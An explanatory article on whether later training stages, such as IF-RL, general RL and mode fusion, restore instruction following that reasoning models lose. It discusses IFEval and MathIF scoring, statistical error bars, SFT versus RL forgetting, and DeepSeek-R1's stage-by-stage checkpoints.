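# Do Later Training Stages Restore Instruction Following in Reasoning Models?

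## What would it mean for a later stage to restore instruction following?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Such models do well at competition mathematics, programming and science questions. Instruction following is the ability to do what a user asks, such as writing a summary in three bullet points, under 100 words and without commas. Developers train reasoning models in several stages, and some of them have found that the stages that improve reasoning make the model worse at following instructions. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, NVIDIA reports that training on reasoning examples "causes a noticeable drop" on a standard instruction-following test. NVIDIA added a dedicated stage to recover the loss.

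A claim that a later stage restored instruction following needs careful checking, because technical reports count successes in different ways and often omit the model's score from before that ability declined.

### From pretraining to a model with two modes

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the total at about 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not had a training stage devoted to doing what a user asks.

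Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides that. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them, penalising it when it gives low probability to the next token of an example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, notes that SFT's weakness is its dependence on the quality and diversity of the examples. For instance, a model trained only on long worked solutions in mathematics learns to write more of them.

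In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example responses. A program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reasoning RL, the reward is based mostly on correctness. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and calculated each answer's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

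DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning inside designated tags. The reward did not depend on whether a response kept to a word limit. A separate penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model gave some general protection to its earlier behavior, though DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

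The later stages use other rewards. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one a judge would prefer. Despite the name, the judge is sometimes another model. DeepSeek, for example, used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to judge the 66,000 pairs in its helpfulness training data.

In IF-RL, reinforcement learning aimed at instruction following, short programs check whether a response meets each stated constraint, and developers turn the results into a reward in different ways. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives a reward of 1 if the response meets every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) adds up a weighted reward for each constraint met, so a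 response that meets only some of them still gets a partial reward. General RL is the broadest of these stages. Alibaba's version for Qwen3 covers more than 20 tasks, including instruction following, formatting and tool use. Its rewards come from fixed rules, a model that grades against a reference answer, and a preference model.

Many reasoning models can also answer directly, without written reasoning. In Qwen3, a short flag in the user or system message selects thinking or non-thinking mode. Alibaba trained the model in both modes through mode fusion, a round of SFT that mixes examples with and without reasoning. The direct examples keep an empty block where the reasoning would go, and a developer can force a direct answer by inserting that empty block. Llama-Nemotron models switch modes based on a line in the system prompt, "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". Both modes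 use the same weights, so any difference in behaviour comes from the switch.

Three well-documented pipelines put these pieces together in roughly the same order.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (flagship models) | Llama-Nemotron Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Base model | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, compressed and then trained further |
| First SFT | Thousands of conversational reasoning examples | A small set of long reasoning traces | About 33 million examples covering both modes |
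| Reasoning RL | Correct answers, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 3,995 problems with checkable answers | Mathematics and science |
| Further SFT | Reasoning and general data | Mode fusion | None |
| Final RL | Correctness, helpfulness and safety | General RL | IF-RL, then RLHF |

The first row matters because NVIDIA started from a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba started from base models.

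### What IFEval counts

Nearly all of the published stage-by-stage evidence on instruction following comes from one benchmark, IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it around 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden keyword, valid JSON or a fixed closing phrase. They attached one to three constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then checked and edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts. The checker tests only the constraints, so a dull or false answer passes if it meets them.

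For one of the prompts, about whether Prada or Nike is the better brand for sneakers, the response must be entirely in English capitals, include a postscript starting with "P.S.", and use the word "sneaker" at least ten times. A response in capitals with the postscript that used the word only nine times would meet two of the three constraints. Instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately, so this response would contribute two successes out of three. Prompt-level accuracy counts a response as a success only if it meets every constraint, so this one would score 0. If the model also met the only constraint in a second prompt, instruction-level accuracy over the pair would be 3 out of 4, or 75%, and prompt-level accuracy would be 1 out of 2, or 50%.

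The second choice is between strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring checks the unedited response. Loose scoring checks eight versions, made by removing any combination of the markdown asterisks, the first line and the last line, or none of them, and accepts the response if any version passes. This allows a response to pass even if it opens with "Sure, here it is". But a response that broke its word limit can also pass if deleting a line brings the count down, so Zhou and colleagues treat loose scoring as a complement to the strict score.

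So one set of responses yields four numbers. In 2023, GPT-4's strict scores were 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level, and its loose scores were 79.3% at the prompt level and 85.4% at the instruction level. Some researchers also publish the average of the four, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) does. For GPT-4, that average would be 81.3%.

Technical reports differ in which score they give. DeepSeek reports a strict prompt-level score of 83.3 for its R1 model, while NVIDIA reports strict instruction-level scores and lists R1 at 88.8. Comparing NVIDIA's 88.9 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra in thinking mode with DeepSeek's 83.3 would suggest a lead of 5.6 points, but the lead is 0.1 when both models are scored at instruction level.

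The gap between prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy also varies from model to model. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) scored nine models at both levels, each with thinking on and off, after removing the reasoning so that the checker saw only the final answer. Instruction-level accuracy was always higher, by 5.6 to 10.6 points, and the gap tended to be wider for weaker models. A model that improves will therefore often appear to gain more at prompt level than at instruction level, so changes measured at different levels, like the scores themselves, are not directly comparable.

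### How large a change has to be

IFEval's 541 prompts are a sample, and another equally good set of 541 would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to estimate this uncertainty. If a model passes a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on IFEval, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/541), or about 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is roughly 76.6% to 83.4%. At 90%, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

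The formula suits prompt-level scores. Instruction-level scores are based on more data points, but constraints within one response tend to be met or missed together. For example, a response in the wrong language may also miss its required keywords. Treating these constraints as independent can make a score look more precise than it is. Miller recommends a correction for such clusters, and on one reading-comprehension benchmark the correction tripled the standard error.

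Judging restoration means comparing two scores. If the two sets of responses were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points for scores near 80%. But two checkpoints answer the same prompts and tend to fail the same ones, so comparing them prompt by prompt usually gives a smaller error. In Senthil Kumar's data, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 73.0% to 70.6% at prompt level with thinking switched on, and 13.5% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The paired standard error is 1.6 points, against 2.7 for the unpaired calculation. The 2.4-point drop is still only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own.

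Developers rarely publish results for individual prompts, so outsiders usually can't do this calculation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a rule of thumb they can use instead. Across many benchmarks and model pairs, the paired error of a difference was about equal to the standard error of one model's own score. For IFEval at around 80%, that is 1.7 points, so a difference needs to reach about 3.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging several answers to each prompt, as NVIDIA did with up to 16, lowers this threshold by reducing the noise from a model answering differently on different tries. It doesn't reduce the noise from which prompts happen to be in the test.

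The error bar also doesn't account for other wordings of the same request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten close variants of every IFEval prompt and counted a success only when a model passed all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 95.9% on the original benchmark, lost 18.3% of its score under that rule, and the smallest Qwen3 model lost 61.8%. Some loss is expected because ten independent tries at 95.9% would all succeed only 66% of the time, and GPT-5 did better than that. The small model's loss is harder to explain this way. A few points regained on IFEval may reflect better handling of its 541 particular wordings.

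### Three scores and a fraction

The word "restore" implies that the model once had the thing. To show it, a developer needs three scores from the same test: a, before any reasoning training; b, after it; and c, after the later stage. Reasoning training here includes SFT on reasoning traces as well as reasoning RL, since either could do the damage. The recovery fraction is the share of the loss that the later stage won back:

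(c − b)/(a − b)

A model that goes from 90 to 80 and then to 87 has recovered 7 points of 10, or 0.7. A value of 0 means the later stage did nothing for the score, and a negative value means it did further harm. A value above 1 means the model ended higher than it began, which sounds like the best outcome but may be a different phenomenon. If the later stage rewarded the very constraint types that IFEval checks, as the reward in *AM-Thinking-v1* did by borrowing IFEval's own checker, the model may have learned something new about those 25 types while whatever it lost elsewhere stayed lost. (IFBench, a benchmark of 58 other constraint types, exists partly to catch this.)

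The fraction is also imprecise because it divides one uncertain difference by another. If the earlier scores of 90, 80 and 87 each come from 541 prompts and their errors are independent, the fraction has a standard error of about 0.18 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.35 to 1.05. The later stage could therefore have recovered anywhere from about a third of the loss to all of it. Pairing the results by prompt would narrow this interval. When the initial loss is only 2 or 3 points, the fraction means little because the loss itself may be due to chance.

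Without a, the fraction can't be calculated. If a developer reports 60 after reasoning RL and 85 at the end, the model may have fallen from 85 and recovered. The scores fit equally well if it started from a base model with little skill at following instructions, lost nothing, and first learned the skill in the later stages. This problem applies to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose developers began from base models. One could use a score from a related model, such as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base by a more conventional route. That comparison helps show what the base could have become, but it can't show that R1 lost something, because R1 never went through V3's instruction training.

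Llama-Nemotron comes closest to supplying a true value for a, with the score of the Llama model that NVIDIA started from. But NVIDIA compressed and retrained that model before any reasoning training began, and either step could have changed the score. The original Llama model also has no thinking mode. If a comes from direct answers and b from answers after a reasoning trace, the difference combines the effects of training and thinking, and Senthil Kumar's 2.4-point gap appeared with no change in the weights.

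### Stage comparisons and ablations

Almost all the published evidence comes from stage comparisons, in which the developer saves a checkpoint after each stage of a single training run and tests them all. These comparisons can show which stage changed a score. If the score is 72 before a stage and 80 after it, and the difference exceeds the noise, then something in that stage raised the score in that run. They also provide evidence about the real model at full scale, which smaller experiments can't.

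A before-and-after comparison gives much less evidence about why instruction following improved. A stage like Qwen3's general RL combines rewards for instruction following, formatting, preferences and tool use, and a single comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't show that the stage was necessary, since a different stage in its place, or simply more SFT, might have worked as well. The order of stages matters too, because a stage may look powerful if an earlier one left easy gains behind. With only one run, we can't tell how much the result would vary if the developer trained again with a different random seed, and the 1.7-point error bar doesn't include that variation.

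An ablation gives better evidence of cause because the researcher removes or changes one component, retrains, and compares the result with an otherwise identical run. DeepSeek did this for its language-consistency reward, which discourages a model from mixing languages in its reasoning. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output easier to read. Pyatkin and colleagues tested instruction following itself by dropping one category of constraint at a time from IF-RL training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while removing letter-case or formatting constraints barely affected them. In another experiment, they changed only the training algorithm and kept the prompts, constraints and checking programs fixed. A difference between such runs can be attributed to the changed component if it is larger than the noise between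 runs.

Even a clean ablation shows only what a component contributed given everything else in that recipe, on that model. Pyatkin and colleagues worked with models of around seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the flagships. Ablating a whole stage of a flagship is less practical. NVIDIA's reasoning RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra alone took about 140,000 GPU-hours, and testing whether that stage damaged instruction following would mean repeating the later stages on a copy that had skipped it. The later stages can take much less compute (NVIDIA's IF-RL ran for fewer than 120 steps), so the more practical experiment is to start from the checkpoint saved after reasoning training and run the final stage twice, once with the instruction-following reward and once without.

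## Does reasoning training lower instruction following, and which part of it does so?

Reasoning training lowers instruction following in most published before-and-after comparisons, and nearly all of the large losses come from supervised fine-tuning. There is less evidence on reasoning RL. It suggests small losses or none, but most of it comes from runs far shorter than those used to train flagship models.

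### Reasoning models and the models they came from

The simplest test compares a reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model its developers started from. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports IFEval scores for three such pairs in which the reasoning model had received only SFT. In all three, the reasoning model scored lower, by far too much to be chance. Prompt-level accuracy fell from 90.4% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to 78.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from it by training on R1's outputs. It fell from 81.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 58.0% for s1-32B, made from it with a small set of reasoning traces, and from 80.0% for a coding version of the same Qwen model to 57.1% for OlympicCoder-32B.

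Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did the same with 16 pairs of popular public models. Across the eight models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, the average prompt-level IFEval score fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. Across the eight fine-tuned on coding, it fell from 75.0% to 45.1%.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models by training them with SFT to imitate R1's responses. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives IFEval and Multi-IF scores for these models and for ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Multi-IF is a test with several turns of conversation in eight languages.

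| Family and size | IFEval, R1-distilled | IFEval, instruction-tuned | Multi-IF, R1-distilled | Multi-IF, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.5 | 79.5 | 31.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 72.6 | 81.0 | 29.8 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 59.0 | 75.0 | 27.0 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 39.9 | 42.5 | 13.3 | 20.2 |

The table compares two ways of training a base model, and shows that models trained to imitate R1 learn less instruction following than models given ordinary instruction training. The gaps should not be read as losses, because DeepSeek started all four distilled models in the table from base models. It started the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an instruction-tuned checkpoint instead. The 1.5B comparison is looser still, because that distilled model came from a mathematics-specialised base.

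The gap is much wider on Multi-IF, which suggests that IFEval, with its single-turn English prompts, understates the difference. But a high IFEval score doesn't always come with a high Multi-IF score. In the same report, OpenAI's o3-mini scores 91.5 on IFEval and only 48.4 on Multi-IF.

### MathIF: instructions attached to mathematics problems

IFEval consists largely of everyday writing requests, so a model trained on mathematics might do badly there because the subject is unfamiliar. Fu and colleagues built the MathIF benchmark to rule out this explanation. They wrote 15 constraints that a program can check, covering length, wording, format, and how a response begins or ends. They also combined these into 30 pairs and 15 triples, discarding combinations whose constraints contradicted each other.

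They then attached the constraints to problems that vary widely in difficulty: 90 each from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad, and all 60 from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Of the resulting 420 prompts, 140 have one constraint, 140 have two and 140 have three. A single character can break a constraint, as when a model that Tang and colleagues describe solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote a capital R in a response that had to be all lowercase.

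MathIF's "hard accuracy" is the share of prompts with every constraint met, like prompt-level accuracy on IFEval. Its "soft accuracy" takes the share of constraints met in each response and averages it over the prompts. A separate score records whether the mathematical answer is right, with and without the constraints in the prompt. Fu and colleagues tested 23 models. The table lists the nine with 14 billion parameters or more, and three smaller ones:

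| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 60.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3 | 60.6 | 67.1 | 51.0 |
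| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 57.3 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 36.0 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 54.5 |
| s1-32B | 21.0 | 41.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 35.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 25.6 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

The other 11 models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, scored between 7.6% and 30.2% on hard accuracy.

The low scores could reflect a hard benchmark rather than damage from reasoning training, and the 23 models include no general-purpose instruction-tuned model for comparison. To provide a comparison, Tang and colleagues ran MathIF on their eight mathematics pairs. The starting models averaged 50.1% hard accuracy and the fine-tuned ones 21.3%, while mathematical correctness rose from 40.6% to 65.0%. So MathIF is hard even for models without reasoning training, but SFT on reasoning traces still cut hard accuracy by more than half.

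Qwen3-32B went through two later training stages, mode fusion and general RL, and Alibaba distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones that had done the same. On IFEval, Qwen3-32B scores 85.0 in thinking mode, 12.5 points above R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On MathIF its lead is only 1.2 points, well within the noise for 420 prompts. Any improvement Qwen3-32B gained from the later stages is therefore barely visible when the instruction comes with a mathematics problem.

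Qwen3-32B's advantage over the distilled model seems to depend on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, it met every constraint 73.3% of the time, against 57.8% for the distilled model. On AIME, the figures were 18.3% and 26.7%. With only 60 AIME prompts, that reversal could be chance, but Qwen3-32B clearly doesn't keep the lead it had on the easier problems. The token limit may be part of the reason. Fu and colleagues stopped responses at 16,384 tokens, less than half of what Alibaba allows on AIME, and a model that is still reasoning at the cutoff hasn't written an answer that could meet the constraints.

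### Longer reasoning and a reminder near the answer

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning was one cause of worse instruction following, since the instruction may be thousands of tokens back by the time a model starts its answer. In all three models they plotted, accuracy was lower for responses with longer reasoning. This is weak evidence, because harder problems produce longer reasoning and might make a model miss the constraints regardless of length.

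A better experiment used the same problems throughout. The researchers added the word "Wait" whenever R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, between two and eight times. Soft accuracy on the GSM8K prompts fell steadily as they added more.

They also ran reasoning RL on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different caps on response length, giving no reward to responses that ran over. Hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.1% with a cap of about 1,000 tokens, but fell to 14.3% with a cap of about 8,000. The average score on mathematics benchmarks ended at 28.7% with the shorter cap and 39.8% with the longer one. The 4.8-point gap in hard accuracy is a little under two standard errors if the responses are treated as independent. These results fit the idea that RL does more harm when it encourages longer reasoning, but they don't establish it.

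In the last intervention, Fu and colleagues added "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and repeated the constraint just before the answer, without changing any weights. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 4.5 points of hard accuracy and lost 9.3 points of correctness. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained only about a point of soft accuracy, and its correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

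At least for Qwen3-32B, a good part of the failure on MathIF can't be due to a missing skill, because a reminder was enough to produce the required behaviour. A later training stage might therefore raise a score by teaching the model to keep track of the instruction while it reasons, without restoring anything that earlier training had erased.

### Separating SFT from RL

Public reasoning models differ in too many ways to tell which training stage lowered their instruction following, so Fu and colleagues trained their own from four Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used 18,000 correct reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, for SFT and rewarded correct answers to math problems in RL.

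The general-purpose 7B base model scored 16.0% hard accuracy on MathIF. SFT lowered this to 7.9%, and RL after SFT lowered it slightly further, to 7.6%. RL applied directly to the base model lowered it to 10.5%, or to 14.5% with a small extra reward for using the markers that enclose the reasoning. So SFT reduced instruction following the most, RL alone reduced it less, and RL after SFT made almost no further difference.

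Fu and colleagues report a slight but consistent drop across all four models. But the other three started with scores of 10% or lower, and no run changed those scores by more than 2.2 points, which is about one standard error of the difference. All four were also base models, so they had no instruction training to lose, and a model that scores 8% has little room to fall.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative version in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model that already scored 69.2 on IFEval. They trained copies of it on the same set of math problems in three ways: SFT on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote in thinking mode, SFT on solutions it wrote in non-thinking mode, and RL with a reward for correct answers.

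| Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-14B-Base) | 13.0 | 69.2 |
| SFT on thinking-mode solutions | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| SFT on non-thinking solutions | 16.0 | 41.4 |
| RL on correct answers | 55.7 | 70.0 |

RL produced the largest gain in mathematics and left the IFEval score unchanged, while both SFT runs lowered it by about 27 points. The non-thinking SFT run did so even though it barely improved the model's performance on competition problems. Long reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, since imitating another model's answers on a single subject was enough to cause the drop.

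Two further groups compared SFT and RL in detail, starting from instruction-tuned models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. As RL improved performance on the new task, the average over six older benchmarks stayed nearly flat. With SFT the average fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. IFEval is one of the six benchmarks, but Shenfeld and colleagues report only the average, so we can't tell how much either method lowered the IFEval score.

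*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters. Its "IFEval" figures come from models trained on IFEval-type instructions, and the "drop" is the average loss on other tasks. These figures are therefore evidence about how instruction training affects other abilities, which is the reverse of the question here. With SFT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25.2 points on instruction following and lost an average of 27.8 on other tasks. With RL, it gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. The equivalent Qwen model gained 24.2 and lost 5.6 with SFT, and gained 17.0 and lost 0.2 with RL.

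Chen and colleagues' runs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, are closer to reasoning training. The other tasks in these runs include instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and safety. SFT on Countdown lowered the Llama model's average score on those tasks by 36.4 points, while RL did not lower it. They also tested the model on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's chat responses beat GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on it.

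### Why RL disturbs a model less

Both groups attribute the difference to where the training examples come from. SFT raises the probability of responses written by someone else, however unlikely the model was to produce them. RL is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own latest responses, so an update can only strengthen or weaken what the model already does.

Shenfeld and colleagues measure the resulting change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, on prompts x from the new task:

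KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The sum runs over possible responses y. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows when the trained model makes the starting model's usual responses unlikely.

In their toy experiment, a small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Suppose the starting network gives each of these a probability of 20%. RL rewards all five equally, so it doesn't push the network to change these probabilities, and the divergence can stay at 0. Now suppose the SFT examples always label even digits as 0, and the network ends up giving 96% to 0 and 1% to each of the other four. It is as accurate as before, but the divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.96) + 0.8 × ln(0.20/0.01), or about 2.1.

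In this toy setting, divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on an old one, whichever method the researchers used. When they used SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the starting network's own answers, it caused even less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters more than the algorithm.

The relationship between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in their models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across several models and tasks, and in some of their runs the SFT variant with the larger divergence forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also notes that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In a three-billion-parameter model, it finds that RL preserves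 more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities.

The evidence that on-policy data itself limits forgetting is stronger. Chen and colleagues removed RL's explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model, and in most cases forgetting stayed as low as before. They also ran SFT on the model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a great deal when they collected those answers once, at the start, but it forgot little or nothing when they collected new ones at each pass through the data.

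### Do short runs tell us about long reasoning RL?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained with RL for one pass through the data, and Chen and colleagues for two. Both runs were far smaller than the reasoning RL behind Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and there are reasons to doubt that their result carries over to that scale.

On-policy training favours the solution to the new task that is nearest to the starting model, but that solution may still be far away. When Chen and colleagues moved the target further from the starting point in a simulation with simple probability distributions, RL began to cause forgetting too. A model that learns to reason for thousands of tokens before answering has arguably moved a long way. DeepSeek penalised drift, but it kept updating the copy of the model from which it measured drift, so the penalty didn't tie the final model to the original.

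Longer responses also allow larger losses on earlier tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how far performance on an earlier task can fall, based on divergence measured on that task's own prompts. Because divergence adds up over tokens, the limit rises with response length. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most √(HD/2), where H is the number of tokens in a response and D is the average divergence per token. With D at 0.0001, a 200-token response could lose at most 10 percentage points, and a 10,000-token response at most 71. Actual losses may be smaller, but a drift too small to matter in short answers could matter after a long reasoning trace.

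Most available results from heavier RL show no clear loss of instruction following. Huan and colleagues' run raised a 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 13.0 to 55.7 with no loss on IFEval. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using reasoning RL with progressively longer responses, scores 14.5% on MathIF, compared with 17.1% for the original model, a difference of about one standard error. DeepSeek-R1's IFEval score was also nearly flat across its first RL stage. The exceptions are the drop in Fu and colleagues' 7B base model and some interference between successive RL stages in other pipelines.

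There is firm evidence that SFT lowers instruction following, at least when the training data are narrow. Instruction-tuned models typically lose between 12 and 30 points on IFEval when trained to imitate another model's solutions in mathematics or code, and NVIDIA also saw a drop after its own SFT stage. These results don't settle the effect of SFT in general, since mode fusion is also SFT but uses a broader mix of examples. Experiments on reasoning RL show that a model can improve greatly in mathematics without getting worse at following instructions, but not that this always happens, particularly at flagship scale. A model that has already lost 20 points to SFT may also have little left to lose during RL.

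## What did each stage of DeepSeek-R1 contribute?

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports benchmark scores for five flagship-scale checkpoints: R1-Zero, three intermediate checkpoints called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and the finished R1. IFEval scores rise at every step, from 46.6 for R1-Zero to 83.3 for R1. However, the five checkpoints don't form a single line of training, and R1 did not inherit R1-Zero's weights, so the rise doesn't by itself show that each stage restored more of the instruction following lost during reasoning RL.

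### Five checkpoints from one base model

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base + reasoning RL | 46.6 | 53.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base + SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples | 71.7 | 77.0 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 + reasoning RL | 72.0 | 73.2 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
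| Dev3 | V3-Base + SFT on 800,000 mixed examples | 78.1 | 75.6 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 + RL on mixed tasks | 83.3 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | V3-Base + conventional instruction training | 86.1 | 85.5 | 70.0 | 39.2 |

The IFEval scores are strict prompt-level scores. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's response with another model's and picks the better one. Arena-Hard uses demanding requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. AlpacaEval's requests are generally easier, and its score corrects for response length.

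DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning the base model, not R1-Zero. For Dev3, it fine-tuned the base model again instead of continuing from Dev2's weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model's reasoning, also describes this restart from the base model. R1 therefore went through only two stages after pretraining, the large SFT stage and the final RL stage. R1-Zero and Dev2 contributed to R1 only through the responses they generated, which DeepSeek turned into training examples.

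DeepSeek went back to a copy of the model from before its instruction following was damaged and trained that copy differently, so R1 isn't a case of a later stage restoring instruction following. DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1 but not of the three Dev checkpoints, so outside researchers can't run other instruction-following tests on those checkpoints.

### R1-Zero's drop from the base model

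R1-Zero scores 12 points below V3-Base on IFEval. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points even if the two models' responses are independent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In most of the smaller experiments, reasoning RL left IFEval scores roughly unchanged. R1-Zero is an exception, and its training run was very long, at 10,400 steps and about 101,000 GPU-hours.

The drop from V3-Base to R1-Zero accounts for only a third of the gap between R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero can't have lost the other 24.7 points, because they lie above V3-Base's score. V3-Base also had no instruction training for R1-Zero to lose. The recovery fraction is (83.3 − 46.6)/(58.6 − 46.6), or about 3.1, but it mostly measures new learning, and it compares models from separate training runs.

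Even the 12-point difference is less certain than the error bar suggests, because a base model can score very differently depending on how it is prompted. DeepSeek describes no separate set-up for testing V3-Base on IFEval, so part of the difference could come from the prompts.

If the drop is real, R1-Zero's reward is a likely cause. In the text that a user would read after the reasoning, only a correct final answer earned reward. When DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's solutions to reasoning problems, it found that this text gave only the final answer. A model that did the same on IFEval would fail many prompts, because it could hardly write 300 words, add a postscript or divide a response into three sections in a single line.

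The same habit would explain R1-Zero's poor results with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, because DeepSeek showed the judge only the text after the reasoning. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, which could violate constraints on the language of a response. DeepSeek doesn't break the IFEval failures down by type of constraint, so the explanation is an inference.

### What a few thousand examples changed

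DeepSeek describes the step from R1-Zero to Dev1 as a substantial improvement in instruction following, and the 25.1-point difference in IFEval is the largest between neighbouring checkpoints. But Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, not R1-Zero, so the gain attributable to cold-start SFT is 13.1 points. That is still a large gain for such a small stage. If the "thousands" of cold-start examples number 5,000, two or three passes in batches of 128 take only about 80 to 120 updates.

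To build the examples, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each problem and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational, first-person style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 then turned R1-Zero's bare answers into full solutions, following instructions to show the key steps, use the language of the question and add nothing beyond the solution.

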